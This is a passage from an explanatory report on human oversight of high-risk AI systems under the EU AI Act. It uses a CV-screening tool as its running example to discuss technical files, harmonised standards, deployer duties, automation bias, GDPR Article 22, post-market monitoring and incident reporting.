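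### What the technical file must contain

The technical file is the set of documents that an assessor or an authority reads to judge whether the system complies. Annex IV lists its contents, several of which concern oversight:

- an assessment of the oversight measures that Article 14 requires, including the technical means that help deployers interpret the outputs;
- a description of the user interface, and the instructions for use;
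- the system's capabilities and limits, its accuracy for particular groups, and the foreseeable ways it could cause harm;
- the testing procedures and metrics, with test reports that the responsible people have dated and signed;
- the harmonised standards that the provider applied or, if it applied none, a detailed description of how it met the requirements instead.

The provider must keep the file for ten years after the system goes on sale. The list does not expressly require a detection rate, so a file could include every listed item and still not show whether recruiters catch one error in ten or nine in ten.

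A more useful file for the CV-screening tool would include the test plan, dated to show that the provider set the pass mark before testing. It would also report who took part, both error rates with their margins of error, and any failed attempts. If recruiters caught 45% of the errors on the first version of the screen and 72% on the third, the file should include both results. The 45% result would show that the test was hard enough to expose a bad design, and the changes between versions would explain why the provider chose the final one.

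### What harmonised standards change

A provider can avoid some of this uncertainty by following a harmonised standard. The standards bodies CEN and CENELEC draft these standards at the Commission's request, and providers don't have to follow them. Once the Commission publishes a standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal, a system that follows the standard is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers.

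According to the European Commission, this presumption of conformity means that public authorities have to disprove conformity. If the provider of the CV-screening tool follows a harmonised standard, an authority has to show that the provider's measures are inadequate, whereas without a standard the provider has to persuade the authority that they are adequate. The presumption does not cover anything the standard leaves out. Each harmonised standard will come with an annex that matches its clauses to the Act's requirements, and a provider should read that annex first.

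The European Commission checks a finished standard against the law before publishing a reference to it, but does not write the technical content. In reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the Commission described standardisation as a private, market-driven activity based on consensus. A member state or the European Parliament can later object to a standard, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the reference.

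The choice between checklists and experiments will therefore matter most in the oversight standard. If the final text accepts a checklist, a provider that completes it will be presumed to comply even if its overseers miss most errors. If the text instead requires a test with real users and a pass mark, it will define "effective" in measurable terms, which Article 14 does not do.

### Where the standards stand

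The Commission requested the standards in May 2023. According to the European Parliament, the standards bodies missed the original deadline of April 2025 and then the extended deadline of August 2025. By 21 October 2026, only one harmonised standard was in place.

That standard is EN 18286, on quality management. Its draft drew 1,288 comments and failed a first vote in an enquiry that closed in January 2026, according to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026). The standards bodies adopted a revised version in July. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presents it as the first standard in support of the AI Act. The presumption has applied since 14 October 2026, when the Commission's decision appeared in the Official Journal, according to the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert.

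EN 18286 covers how a provider organises its work and creates no presumption that a particular product's oversight is effective. Even if the provider of the CV-screening tool followed the standard in full, it would still need separate evidence that the tool complies with Article 14.

The oversight standard, prEN 18229-3, is still a draft, which DIN (2026) published on 7 August 2026 and opened to comments from the German public until 7 October. EN 18286 took about eight and a half months to get from the end of its enquiry to the Official Journal. At the same pace, the oversight standard would appear there in late June 2027, about five months before the CV-screening tool must comply. That would leave little time to redesign a screen and test it with 51 recruiters, so the provider should start from the draft and adjust later.

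Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, complained to the European Ombudsman that a few large companies dominate the drafting of these standards and that the public cannot find out whom the experts work for. When the group asked for the experts' affiliations, the Commission replied that it held no documents showing them. Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho found no maladministration in her decision of 25 November, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), and accepted that the Commission reviews the substance of standards before approving them. She still suggested ways to make the standards bodies more open, and her office publicised these suggestions two days later in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

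The suggestions are not binding, and the existing standard remains valid. But rejected applicants have as much at stake as software companies in what counts as effective oversight, and they are much less likely to have an expert present when this is discussed.

### Green's case for proof before use

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) that people are mostly unable to do what oversight rules expect of them. He argues that the rules also legitimise flawed systems. An agency can adopt a questionable algorithm by promising that an official will check the algorithm's decisions. If the algorithm fails, the agency and its supplier can blame the official.

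The hiring example shows how this could happen under the AI Act. The tool could carry the CE marking even though 586 applicants a year lose their chance through errors that nobody corrects, and the employer could truthfully tell these applicants that a recruiter supervises the process.

Green proposes that before an institution adopts an algorithm, it should have to justify using one at all and provide evidence that the planned oversight works, and that the public should be able to examine both. Article 14 is stricter than many of the rules he criticises, since it requires oversight to be effective and regulates the product as well as the person overseeing it. But it lets the provider of the CV-screening tool judge its own evidence, and the Act does not require a public vote or hearing before an employer uses the tool.

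Langer and colleagues worry that resource-intensive testing would burden companies, but in the hiring example the cost looks bearable. The test with 51 recruiters takes about 384 hours, or roughly 19,000 euros at 50 euros an hour. Even if preparation and analysis added three times that amount, the total would be about 77,000 euros, less than 0.4% of the provider's annual turnover. If the test led to a design that raised the detection rate from 30% to 66%, recruiters at this one employer would correct about 136 more wrong rejections a year. With ten such customers, the test would cost about 56 euros per additional correction in the first year, excluding the cost of the redesign.

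The objection is stronger if every institution has to provide its own proof, as Green's proposal implies. The employer's recruiters spend 250 hours a year on the planned reviews, so a 384-hour test would take longer than a full year of the reviews it was meant to check. As a reasonable compromise, the provider could run the full test under several typical working conditions, and each employer could hold a short session to confirm that its own conditions are similar. Small providers could share the cost of test cases through an industry association.

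Green's proposal has a more serious difficulty with very accurate tools. A head-scan tool might help radiologists find many more bleeds overall, even if they rarely noticed the few it missed. Patients would lose out if a hospital had to wait for proof that could require 160,000 scans. Here the manufacturer should provide the evidence it can afford, from a test with a high rate of planted errors, and state that the detection rate in real use may be lower. Neither difficulty excuses the provider of the CV-screening tool from testing, because that tool's errors are common enough to test for at a modest price.

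## Handing oversight to the deployer

A provider's test shows how well recruiters catch errors under test conditions. After the sale, the employer decides who reviews the rejections, how much time reviewers get and what happens to those who disagree with the tool. Article 26 of the AI Act regulates these choices but leaves most of the details open.

### What Article 26 requires

The European Commission's *Article 26* page gives the deployer's duties in full. They start on the same dates as Article 14. In the hiring example, the employer must:

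- take technical and organisational measures to ensure that its staff follow the instructions for use;
- assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support;
- ensure that the input data suits the tool's purpose, as far as it controls the data;
- monitor the tool, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months;
- tell applicants that it is using the tool on them and, if its own staff can apply, inform them and their representatives first;
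- suspend the tool and alert others if it may present a risk.

It is disputed whether a deployer must carry out the oversight measures that the provider specifies. Wojdyło's view that it must is the stronger one, given the wording of Article 26(3), which leaves the deployer free to organise its resources "for the purpose of implementing the human oversight measures indicated by the provider". That freedom concerns how to implement the measures, and the provision would make little sense if the deployer could skip them.

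The AI Omnibus weakened a related duty on AI literacy. Providers and deployers must now support their staff in developing it, but they no longer have to ensure a sufficient level. But Article 26 still requires overseers of high-risk AI systems to have the competence and training the job needs.

### Twelve assumptions that often fail

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which checks how EU institutions handle personal data, rejects twelve common assumptions about oversight in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), part of its TechDispatch series. Two concern the technology: that a system will encounter only the conditions its designers expected, and that it will hand unusual cases to a person.

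Seven of the ten assumptions concern people and systems together: that automation leaves human judgement unaffected, that a decision is not automated if a person supervises it, that overseers have the authority to decide, that people and machines work better together, that overseers have suitable means to override the system, that explanations improve oversight, and that oversight can make up for a system's defects. The other three are that overseers know what to do, are able to do it, and have fitting intentions.

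Several of these failed at once in Polish job centres. Between 2014 and 2019, the centres used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories, which determined how much support each person got. Advisers could override the result, but they had too many cases, too little training and no clear rules on when to do so. Some managers also discouraged or banned overrides for fear of scrutiny from above. A better interface might have helped, since advisers found the results hard to assess, but it would not have reduced their caseloads or changed their managers' orders.

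Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sent debt notices to welfare recipients from 2016 to 2019, failed for a similar reason. According to TechDispatch, staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, but their targets rewarded the number they issued, and many did not review them properly.

### Whom to appoint

An overseer should be able to do the task without the system. For the CV-screening tool, that means a recruiter who knows the jobs and could judge an application unaided. The recruiter also needs the power to put an applicant back on the shortlist without asking a manager each time.

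An overseer's incentives matter as much as their skill. The employer should not appoint someone whose bonus depends on filling posts quickly. Choosing well-meaning people is not enough either. TechDispatch reports that professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study tended to put their company's interests before fairness, even when nobody had stated those interests. The employer should therefore state in writing that finding wrongly rejected applicants is part of the overseer's job.

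The EDPS recommends that training cover how the system works, examples of its failures, the actions and tools available to the overseer, the purpose of the review, and criteria for a good decision when there is no clear right answer. It cites research in which people who experienced failures during training showed less automation bias. A session in the tool's forced-error mode is therefore likely to be more useful than a presentation about bias.

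The employer needs at least two trained recruiters, because flagged cases keep arriving when one is on holiday. Having two also lets the employer check the reviews. If both independently read the same fifty CVs each quarter, their disagreements will show where the criteria are unclear.

### How many cases per hour

Neither the Act nor the EDPS sets an hourly limit on reviews, but the employer can derive one from the provider's test. If recruiters passed the test with five minutes per CV, it supports at most 12 cases an hour. Breaks and the time needed to record reasons make ten more realistic, so the 3,000 planned reviews would take 300 hours a year instead of 250. Since these hours reduce the savings that attract buyers, the employer should ask for the test report and not rely on the sales material.

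The alerts flag about 40 rejections a week on an annual average, but a popular vacancy might produce 200 in one week. A recruiter who reads ten an hour would need 20 hours to review them before the five-day hold on rejection letters runs out. The employer can bring in a second recruiter or hold the letters longer. Asking one recruiter to read faster would take the review outside the conditions in which the provider tested it.

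Airports keep screeners attentive during long runs of harmless luggage by using software that adds fictional weapons to the X-ray images and immediately shows the screener whether they spotted them. The employer could do the same with fictitious applicants. AESIA's objection to planting errors in live use would not apply, as long as the software removes each fictitious applicant afterwards. If one review in fifty were fictitious, the employer would have 60 such cases a year, enough to estimate a detection rate of 30% to within about 12 percentage points.

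### Protecting someone who overrides

People who fear consequences for disagreeing with a system will tend to agree with it. TechDispatch treats the absence of such fear as a condition of real authority. A written policy for the employer could contain four rules:

- An override made in good faith does not count against the recruiter, even if the tool turns out to have been right.
- Nobody sets a target for the number of overrides, high or low.
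- A manager who reverses an override records the reason under their own name.
- Anyone who checks the recruiter's work looks at approvals as well as overrides.

The last rule is the easiest to forget. In the earlier calculation's 2,000 flagged cases, the recruiter makes 188 overrides, 83 of them mistaken, and misses 245 wrong rejections. A manager who checked only the overrides would see the 83 mistakes but none of the 245 missed rejections, and the recruiter would soon learn that agreeing with the tool is safer.

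An overseer's rate of agreement with a system is a poor measure of their independence. An audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendation in 95% of cases. This may reflect automation bias, but a perfect recruiter who read all 14,000 rejections in the hiring example would also agree with the tool 95% of the time, because 95% of the rejections are correct. To distinguish automation bias from good judgment, the employer has to look at what recruiters do when the tool is wrong.

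### When to report a problem and when to stop

Article 26(5) requires a deployer to suspend a system if the deployer has reason to consider, even without proof, that using it according to the instructions may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The legal definition of such a risk refers to harm beyond what is reasonable and acceptable for the product's purpose. The instructions already state that one rejection in twenty is wrong, so an ordinary error does not trigger the duty.

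An escalation plan for the employer might look like this:

| What happens | What the employer does |
|---|---|
| A recruiter finds one wrong rejection | Corrects it and records the reason |
| The same fault appears several times in a month | Sends the cases to the provider |
| Errors clearly exceed the rate in the instructions, or rejections of one group jump without explanation | Suspends the screening, and tells the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay |
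| A serious incident occurs, such as unlawful discrimination against applicants | Immediately tells the provider first, then the importer or distributor and the authority |

The recruiter should be able to stop the screening first and explain afterwards. If the harm comes from staff ignoring the instructions, the duty to suspend does not literally apply, but the employer is already breaching its duty to follow those instructions.

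The monthly sample may not reveal that errors have increased. If the share of wrong rejections among its 83 or so cases rose from 3% to 10%, the recruiter from the earlier calculation would overturn about six cases instead of five. To notice the change, the employer needs a more reliable review of the sample. For example, two experienced recruiters could assess the cases without seeing the tool's result, then discuss those on which they disagree.

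### The fundamental rights impact assessment

Some deployers must also assess, before first use, how a high-risk AI system could affect people's fundamental rights. Article 27, as reproduced in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, applies to public bodies, to private organisations that provide public services, and to anyone who uses AI for credit scoring or pricing life and health insurance. It covers only Annex III systems, except those for critical infrastructure.

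The private employer in the hiring example therefore does not need an assessment, but a city council that buys the same tool does. The hospital does not need one for the head-scan tool, because that tool is high-risk under Annex I.

The assessment describes how and how often the deployer will use the system, who is likely to be affected, and the specific risks to them. It also describes how the deployer will implement human oversight and what the deployer will do if harm occurs, including how people can complain. The deployer sends the results to the market surveillance authority and updates the assessment when any of these details change.

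The AI Office, the part of the Commission that helps to implement the Act, has drafted a template questionnaire for the fundamental rights impact assessment. The Commission invites comments on the draft until 15 January 2027 (*Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, 2026). Deployers will have to use the final version, and the duty to carry out the assessment applies from 2 December 2027.

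Deployers can reuse work from the impact assessment that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, requires for risky uses of personal data. Under the earlier wording, on Mishcon de Reya's *Article 27* page, the Article 27 assessment "shall complement" the GDPR one. The current text lets deployers refer to the relevant parts of the GDPR assessment or copy them in.

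Article 27 requires a description of the oversight but no evidence that it works. The council could truthfully write that trained recruiters review flagged cases without mentioning that each recruiter has 60 cases an hour. The description would be more useful if it included the planned hours, the expected number of cases and the detection rate from the provider's test. A private employer could usefully answer the same questions, though it does not have to.

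### When the deployer becomes the provider

An employer that adapts the tool to its own needs becomes its provider under Article 25 if the modification is substantial. A modification is substantial if the original provider did not plan for it in the conformity assessment and it affects the tool's compliance or changes its intended purpose.

The employer can safely extend the hold on rejection letters from five days to ten if the instructions offer that setting. Connecting the tool to letter software that ignores the hold is unsafe because it bypasses one of the measures that make oversight possible. Using the tool to decide which existing employees to dismiss would change its purpose. If the employer puts its own name on the tool, the two companies can agree by contract to divide the provider's work differently.

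The original company then stops being the provider of that system. It normally has to help the employer, for example by explaining known failure modes, but the employer would still have to carry out the conformity assessment, and the existing evidence about oversight would no longer match the changed tool. Asking the provider to make and test the change is usually cheaper.

### Who can act on the causes of automation bias

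Many causes of automation bias lie within the deployer's control. Laux and Ruschemeier list factors that psychologists associate with it: tiredness, conscientiousness, training, workload, the complexity of the task, accountability for the outcome, the social environment, and the information and interface the person sees. The provider controls the interface and the instructions but hardly any of the rest. Yet Article 14(4)(b) requires the provider to enable overseers to remain aware of the bias, and Article 26, on deployers' obligations, does not mention it.

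This division gives both sides a reason to do little. The provider may consider its duty done once it adds a line to the manual about people's tendency to trust computers. If recruiters then approve rejections without reading them, the provider can blame the employer's workload, and the employer can reply that the Act gives it no duty concerning automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier also see an incentive for providers to make overseers too sceptical. The Act names only over-reliance as a bias, and when overseers wrongly override the system, the deployer and the people affected bear the consequences.

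They argue that Article 26(2) implies a duty for the deployer to enable overseers to be aware of the bias, as far as the deployer controls its causes, because the competence, training and support overseers need depend on what Article 14 expects of them. They also argue that an ineffective warning does not discharge the provider's duty, because Article 14 requires effective oversight. No court has ruled on this, but the wording supports them, since a recruiter with 60 cases an hour does not have "the necessary support" in any ordinary sense.

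A breach would still be hard to prove. One missed error is weak evidence, because an attentive recruiter could have missed it too. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on psychologists who examine the training material and look for signs of inattention in the logs' time stamps. The employer can delete its logs after six months unless other law requires it to keep them longer, so the best evidence may be gone by the time an applicant complains.

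The mismatch may be smaller than it appears from the list of factors, which does not show how much each one matters. In the experiments on reducing automation bias, the best result came from displaying uncertainty, which is the provider's job, and the evidence on time pressure was inconclusive. Laux and Ruschemeier want harmonised standards to refer to the current state of research, which would allow the division of work between providers and deployers to change as the evidence improves.

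Providers can set requirements for the deployer in the instructions for use without waiting for a court or a standard. For example, they can require a minimum level of experience, a maximum of 12 cases an hour and a yearly session with planted errors. Article 26(1) then obliges the employer, as deployer, to follow the instructions. The interface can enforce some of these requirements by warning a recruiter who is going too fast.

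The provider also has to know something about the deployer's workplace. In *Better together*, Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025) criticise the Act for letting the provider choose the oversight measures without requiring it to cooperate with the deployer, who knows the context. They propose that the two discuss the measures before the system is first used. A provider with hundreds of customers cannot hold long consultations with each, but a one-page questionnaire about caseloads, staff and bonuses would identify the employers whose oversight plans cannot work.

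### Real and token involvement under the GDPR

The problem of token human involvement arose in data protection law before the AI Act. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand that a human reconsider the case. Employers already have to comply with this article.

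A decision still falls under Article 22 of the GDPR if a person merely confirms the computer's result. Corrêa and colleagues cite 2018 guidance from Europe's data protection authorities, under which human review must be more than a "token gesture" and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. They also cite a Court of Justice ruling on air passenger data, which requires states to give clear and precise rules to the officials who review matches.

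The Court of Justice went further in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated a score for her. The court held that calculating the score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on the score. Laux and Ruschemeier think the test is whether the final decision rests decisively on the automated one, even if the person responsible has real power to decide otherwise. Corrêa and colleagues read the judgment less strictly, as requiring human involvement that is significant and can influence the outcome. The stricter reading fits the case better, since the bank was formally free to lend despite a low score.

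In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled against Uber in a case about drivers whose accounts the company had closed for suspected fraud. Uber argued that its staff had made the decisions, but the court found that Uber had not shown that their involvement was more than symbolic. In a parallel case, the court ordered Ola, another ride-hailing company, to disclose information about the fraud scores it gave its drivers. An employer that relies on human review should therefore be able to show who carried it out, what they knew and what they looked at.

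Article 22 of the GDPR is a serious problem for the employer in the hiring example, because recruiters read only 3,000 of the 14,000 rejections under the oversight plan. The other 11,000 applicants receive a decision that no human has considered, so the employer needs an exception for them. The 2018 guidance accepts that a company with tens of thousands of applications for one post may need an automated first selection, but 20,000 applications a year spread over many posts make a weaker case. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a rewording of Article 22 that would make the contract exception easier to use, so the employer should check the text in force.

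If an exception applies, the employer has to plan for applicants who ask for a human decision. If one in twenty of the 11,000 asked, recruiters would have to read 550 more CVs, which would take 55 hours at ten an hour. Without an exception, a recruiter would have to make a genuine decision on every rejection, or the tool would have to stop rejecting people. The 3,000 reviewed cases could also count as automated. The EDPS paper offers no legal interpretation, but it advises deployers to treat a system as automated wherever staff rely heavily on its recommendations.

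Much of this case law could help a court interpret Articles 14 and 26, which also depend on an overseer's authority, competence and knowledge. But a recruiter who reads every CV carefully and makes up their own mind satisfies Article 22 of the GDPR even if they miss 70% of the tool's errors, whereas Article 14 is meant to reduce those errors. Conversely, a provider may build a tool that people can oversee well, but an employer may let it reject applicants with hardly any review. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore argue that a decision can still count as automated under Article 22 when both companies have met their duties under the AI Act.

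They also conclude that a provider that only supplies the tool is usually not responsible for how the employer processes applicants' data, so the employer alone is responsible for a breach of Article 22. A careful provider will still state in the instructions which settings let applications be rejected without anyone reading them, because the employer may otherwise learn of the problem from an applicant's complaint.

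## Monitoring after sale and the provider's commercial interests

Once an employer starts using the CV-screening tool, people at both the provider and the employer watch how it performs, for different reasons. All of this is called monitoring, so a provider can easily do one kind and believe it has done another.

| Kind of monitoring | Who does it | What they look at | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
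| Overseer's monitoring | The recruiter | Outputs and anomalies while the tool is running | To correct an error before it harms someone |
| Post-market monitoring | The provider | Data from all customers over the tool's lifetime | To check that the tool still meets the Act's requirements |
| Business monitoring | The provider | Usage, complaints and cancelled contracts | To improve the product, send bills, keep customers and prepare for disputes |

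When a recruiter overrides a hiring system's rejection, the applicant gets another chance. A safety analyst at the provider counts the override to see whether the system is misjudging career breaks more often. A product manager may see the same override only as an extra step that slowed the customer down.

Monitoring for business purposes does not fulfil the legal duty of post-market monitoring. The Act defines that monitoring by its purpose: identifying any need for immediate corrective or preventive action (Osborne Clarke's marked-up text). A dashboard showing logins and processed CVs does not serve that purpose, however detailed it is.

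### What the logs contain and who holds them

Post-market monitoring depends on logs, the records that a system makes automatically as it runs. Article 12 requires logging to help identify risks and substantial modifications, and to support the provider's post-market monitoring and the deployer's monitoring (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 12*). It sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification: the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result.

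The provider of the CV-screening tool could therefore log every score and software error but leave out whether a recruiter opened the CV. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues that such logs do not satisfy Article 12 when people and AI work together, because many failures come from unclear roles or from oversight that nobody exercised. It proposes recording, among other things, each oversight checkpoint, each change in who has authority, and who made the final decision.

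Article 12 alone gives weak support for requiring logs to cover the overseer, since it mentions reviewers only for biometric systems. The draft logging standard, prEN 18229-1, also lists the people involved in review only under its biometric heading. Article 72 gives better support. It requires the provider to evaluate whether the system still complies with the product requirements, including Article 14, and a provider can hardly do that with logs that omit the overseer. For each rejection, the CV-screening tool should record the software version, any alert, when the recruiter opened the CV, what they decided and when the letter went out.

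Article 19 requires the provider to keep the logs under its control for at least six months (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 19*), and Article 26 requires the same of the deployer. Neither article gives the provider or the deployer a right to the other's logs. If the CV-screening tool runs on the provider's servers, the provider has the logs, but it normally processes applicants' data on the employer's behalf and may not reuse that data freely. If the head-scan tool runs on the hospital's own computers, the manufacturer may have no logs.

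Even the company that holds the logs may struggle to produce them. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that mid-sized companies usually have retention policies but often cannot prove that those policies cover a particular AI system, or that anyone knows how to retrieve the logs.

### Post-market monitoring under Article 72

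The provider must "actively and systematically" collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, according to the European Commission's *Article 72* page. But the article provides only that this data "may be provided by deployers" or come from other sources. Article 26(5) requires deployers to inform providers "where relevant", which makes it easy for an employer to send nothing.

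The provider should therefore agree on access in the sales contract, while the employer still wants something from the provider. A monthly export without applicants' names could contain the number of rejections, alerts and overrides, the reasons for the overrides, and the results of the monthly sample. The provider should keep these totals for longer than six months so that it can compare one year with the next.

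Pooling employers' data lets the provider detect changes in the error rate that no single employer can. One employer rereads about 83 randomly chosen rejections a month. If the share of wrong rejections rose from 3% to 5%, that employer would find about four errors in its sample instead of two or three, which could easily be chance. Across twenty such employers, the monthly total would rise from about 50 to 83, which is very unlikely to be chance. This works only if experienced recruiters judge the samples carefully enough to recognise the errors.

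The provider must set out this work in a post-market monitoring plan before sale, because the plan is part of the technical file. The Commission was going to impose a binding template, but the AI Omnibus replaced this with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027. That is three months before the CV-screening tool must comply, so its provider should draft a plan now. The maker of the head-scan tool can add the missing elements to the monitoring plan it already has under medical device law, if the result protects people equally well.

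### When to report a serious incident

Monitoring may reveal a serious incident, which the provider must report under Article 73 to the market surveillance authority, the public body that checks systems on the market. The term covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, and breaches of EU law intended to protect fundamental rights.

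The provider must report the incident immediately, and no later than 15 days after becoming aware of it. The limit is 10 days for a death, and two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement, such as the same unlawful practice harming people in three member states at once. A provider that does not yet have all the facts can send an incomplete first report.

A provider may still have to report a serious incident even if a recruiter was involved. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) counts indirect harm. In one of its examples, a recruitment system discards highly qualified candidates because of their gender or ethnicity, and the employer then considers only those who passed. In another, a wrong image analysis leads a doctor to a wrong diagnosis.

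The draft also narrows the duty in two ways. Providers must report breaches of fundamental rights only if they interfere significantly with those rights on a large scale, so neither one mistaken rejection nor 700 with no pattern would count. The draft also excludes incidents caused by users' "wrong, unexpected use and unexpected errors", and a provider might be tempted to describe every error that a recruiter missed this way. However, the duty still covers reasonably foreseeable misuse, and it is foreseeable that a hurried recruiter will approve rejections in bulk.

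The provider should also report the fault with career breaks if it wrongly excludes women on a large scale, even though the tool never uses gender directly. The draft's examples include a lending model that uses postcodes and therefore rejects applicants from mostly minority neighbourhoods. Career breaks could stand in for gender in the same way.

For medical devices, Article 73 covers only breaches of fundamental rights. If a patient dies because the head-scan tool missed a bleed, the manufacturer reports the death under medical device law instead.

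Deployers must also inform the provider "immediately", which the draft interprets as within 24 hours. If the provider does not answer within another 24 hours, the deployer must take over its reporting duties. The provider must investigate, but until it has informed the authority, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later search for the cause. A software company's instinct is to release a fix the same evening, but this could destroy the evidence. It is safer to pause the screening and preserve the model and the logs.

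Published sources give different start dates for the duties in Articles 72 and 73. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* page gives 2 August 2026. *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, a page by Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, gives 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. That page still lists the incident guidance as a draft. The dates differ because the Omnibus postponed three sections of Chapter III, while Articles 72 and 73 are in Chapter IX. The later dates are more plausible, because the postponed sections include the rules that make a system high-risk.

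### Errors that customers notice and errors they don't

A provider also has a commercial reason to find errors that customers can notice, because those customers may leave. If the CV-screening tool recommends unsuitable people, recruiters discover this in interviews and complain. Radiologists who read every scan will discover many of the bleeds that the head-scan tool missed, and a hospital that loses confidence in the tool can stop paying for it.

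When a hiring tool wrongly rejects an applicant, the provider rarely gets a complaint from its customer. The customer is the employer, which usually fills the post with someone else and never learns of the mistake. An employer might notice if it has three applicants for a nursing post, but it will not if it has 300 for an office job.

Customer feedback therefore pushes the tool towards shortlisting fewer unsuitable people, even if it also rejects more people who are suitable. For example, an update might remove 300 unsuitable people from an employer's shortlists but wrongly reject another 100 suitable ones. Recruiters would hold fewer pointless interviews, complaints would fall, and the product team would record an improvement, without anyone at the provider intending harm. Only a deliberate search for wrong rejections, such as the monthly sample, would reveal the problem.

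### What careful review costs

Most of the employer's savings come from CVs that nobody reads. Suppose a recruiter costs 40 euros an hour and takes three minutes to read a CV without the tool. The table compares ways of handling the 14,000 rejections.

| Review | Hours a year | Cost | Saving compared with reading all 14,000 CVs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three minutes for every rejection | 700 | €28,000 | None |
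| The planned 3,000 reviews, at ten an hour | 300 | €12,000 | €16,000 |
| Thirty seconds for every rejection | 117 | €4,700 | €23,300 |
| No review | 0 | €0 | €28,000 |

An employer whose staff spend three minutes reviewing each rejection saves no time on those CVs, so it has little reason to buy the tool. If they spend thirty seconds instead, the employer keeps most of the time saving and can still report that a person reviewed every case.

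The planned reviews are a better use of money than a uniform three-minute review of everything. If recruiters catch 30% of the errors they see, they correct about 114 wrong rejections at 105 euros each under the plan, compared with 210 at 133 euros each if they review everything. Either price seems low for a fair chance at a job, but the employer pays it and most of the benefit goes to the applicant.

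This affects what the provider can sell, because a competitor whose screen encourages thirty-second reviews saves the employer 7,300 euros a year more than the careful provider does. Buyers can see that difference in a sales presentation, but they can compare detection rates only if both companies have measured and published them.

### Review under pressure at US health insurers

Reporting on the American health insurer Cigna shows how little human review can take place under this pressure. In March 2023, the news organisation ProPublica described a Cigna system that compared diagnoses with the tests and treatments the company would pay for. When they did not match, Cigna's doctors signed off the refusals in batches. According to internal documents, they refused more than 300,000 payment requests over two months in 2022 and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

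At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 refusals take 100 hours of doctors' time; at three minutes each, they would have taken 15,000 hours. Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete, and said that the system used simple sorting technology, not AI, to speed up payment for routine procedures. Patients sued the company in California later that year. Whether or not the system counts as AI, the doctors cannot have reviewed each patient's case before approving the refusals, because nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds.

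UnitedHealth, another insurer, faced a related accusation about an algorithm that predicts how long older patients will need rehabilitation. In November 2023, the medical news site STAT reported that managers at a subsidiary had told staff to keep patients' stays within 1% of the predicted length. UnitedHealth says the tool only guides its staff and does not decide on coverage. Families sued, and in February 2025 a federal court in Minnesota dismissed most of their claims but allowed those for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith to proceed. If the report is accurate, staff had the formal power to disagree with the algorithm, but their managers had set a target that discouraged them from doing so.

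In both cases, the tool and the staff who applied it belonged to the same group of companies, so the group that could have slowed the review also gained from its speed. In the hiring example, the provider and the employer are separate companies, but the provider earns its money by satisfying the employer, and quick reviews satisfy the employer.

### Overrides, logs and secrecy

Product teams try to remove anything that slows users down, and overrides do. If a team added a confirmation box to the override function, overrides might fall from 6% of cases to 3% even though the tool made errors as often as before. The team could then wrongly conclude that recruiters trust the tool more. The provider should require its safety analysts' approval for any change to the intervention functions, and repeat the oversight test if the change could affect how people use them.

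The opposite mistake is to treat every override as a correction and retrain the tool on it. In the earlier calculation, 24% of overrides were correct, so about three in four of these training examples would be wrong. The tool could also learn the recruiters' own preferences about whom to hire. An experienced recruiter should check the overrides before the provider uses them as training data.

Detailed logs create another conflict, because a court could later use them as evidence against the provider. A log showing that recruiters spent four seconds per case, and that the provider knew, is worse for the provider than no log. This gives its lawyers a reason to recommend recording little and deleting the logs after six months. Article 72 limits that strategy, since a provider that avoids collecting data on oversight is not monitoring "actively and systematically". But it does not list the data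 that the provider must have, so an authority would have to argue case by case that a provider had collected too little.

Data protection and trade secrets can also block access, sometimes for good reasons. An employer should not send a software company thousands of named CVs just so the company can count errors. But totals and case records without names are enough for most monitoring. Checking for ethnic bias may require sensitive data, and the Omnibus now lets deployers of high-risk AI systems, as well as providers, process such data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The employer must apply strict safeguards, but data protection law does not completely ban such checks.

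Providers may refuse to explain a score because the method is a trade secret. The Court of Justice limited this defence in February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a case about a woman who was refused a mobile phone contract because of an automated credit check. A company that invokes trade secrets against a person's right to an explanation must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the two interests. A provider of a hiring tool should expect the same when a rejected applicant asks the employer how the tool reached its result, and should prepare an explanation it is willing to disclose.

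### What override rates and review times reveal

Override rates and review times are the easiest data on oversight to collect because the software can record both automatically, but neither measures how many errors recruiters catch.

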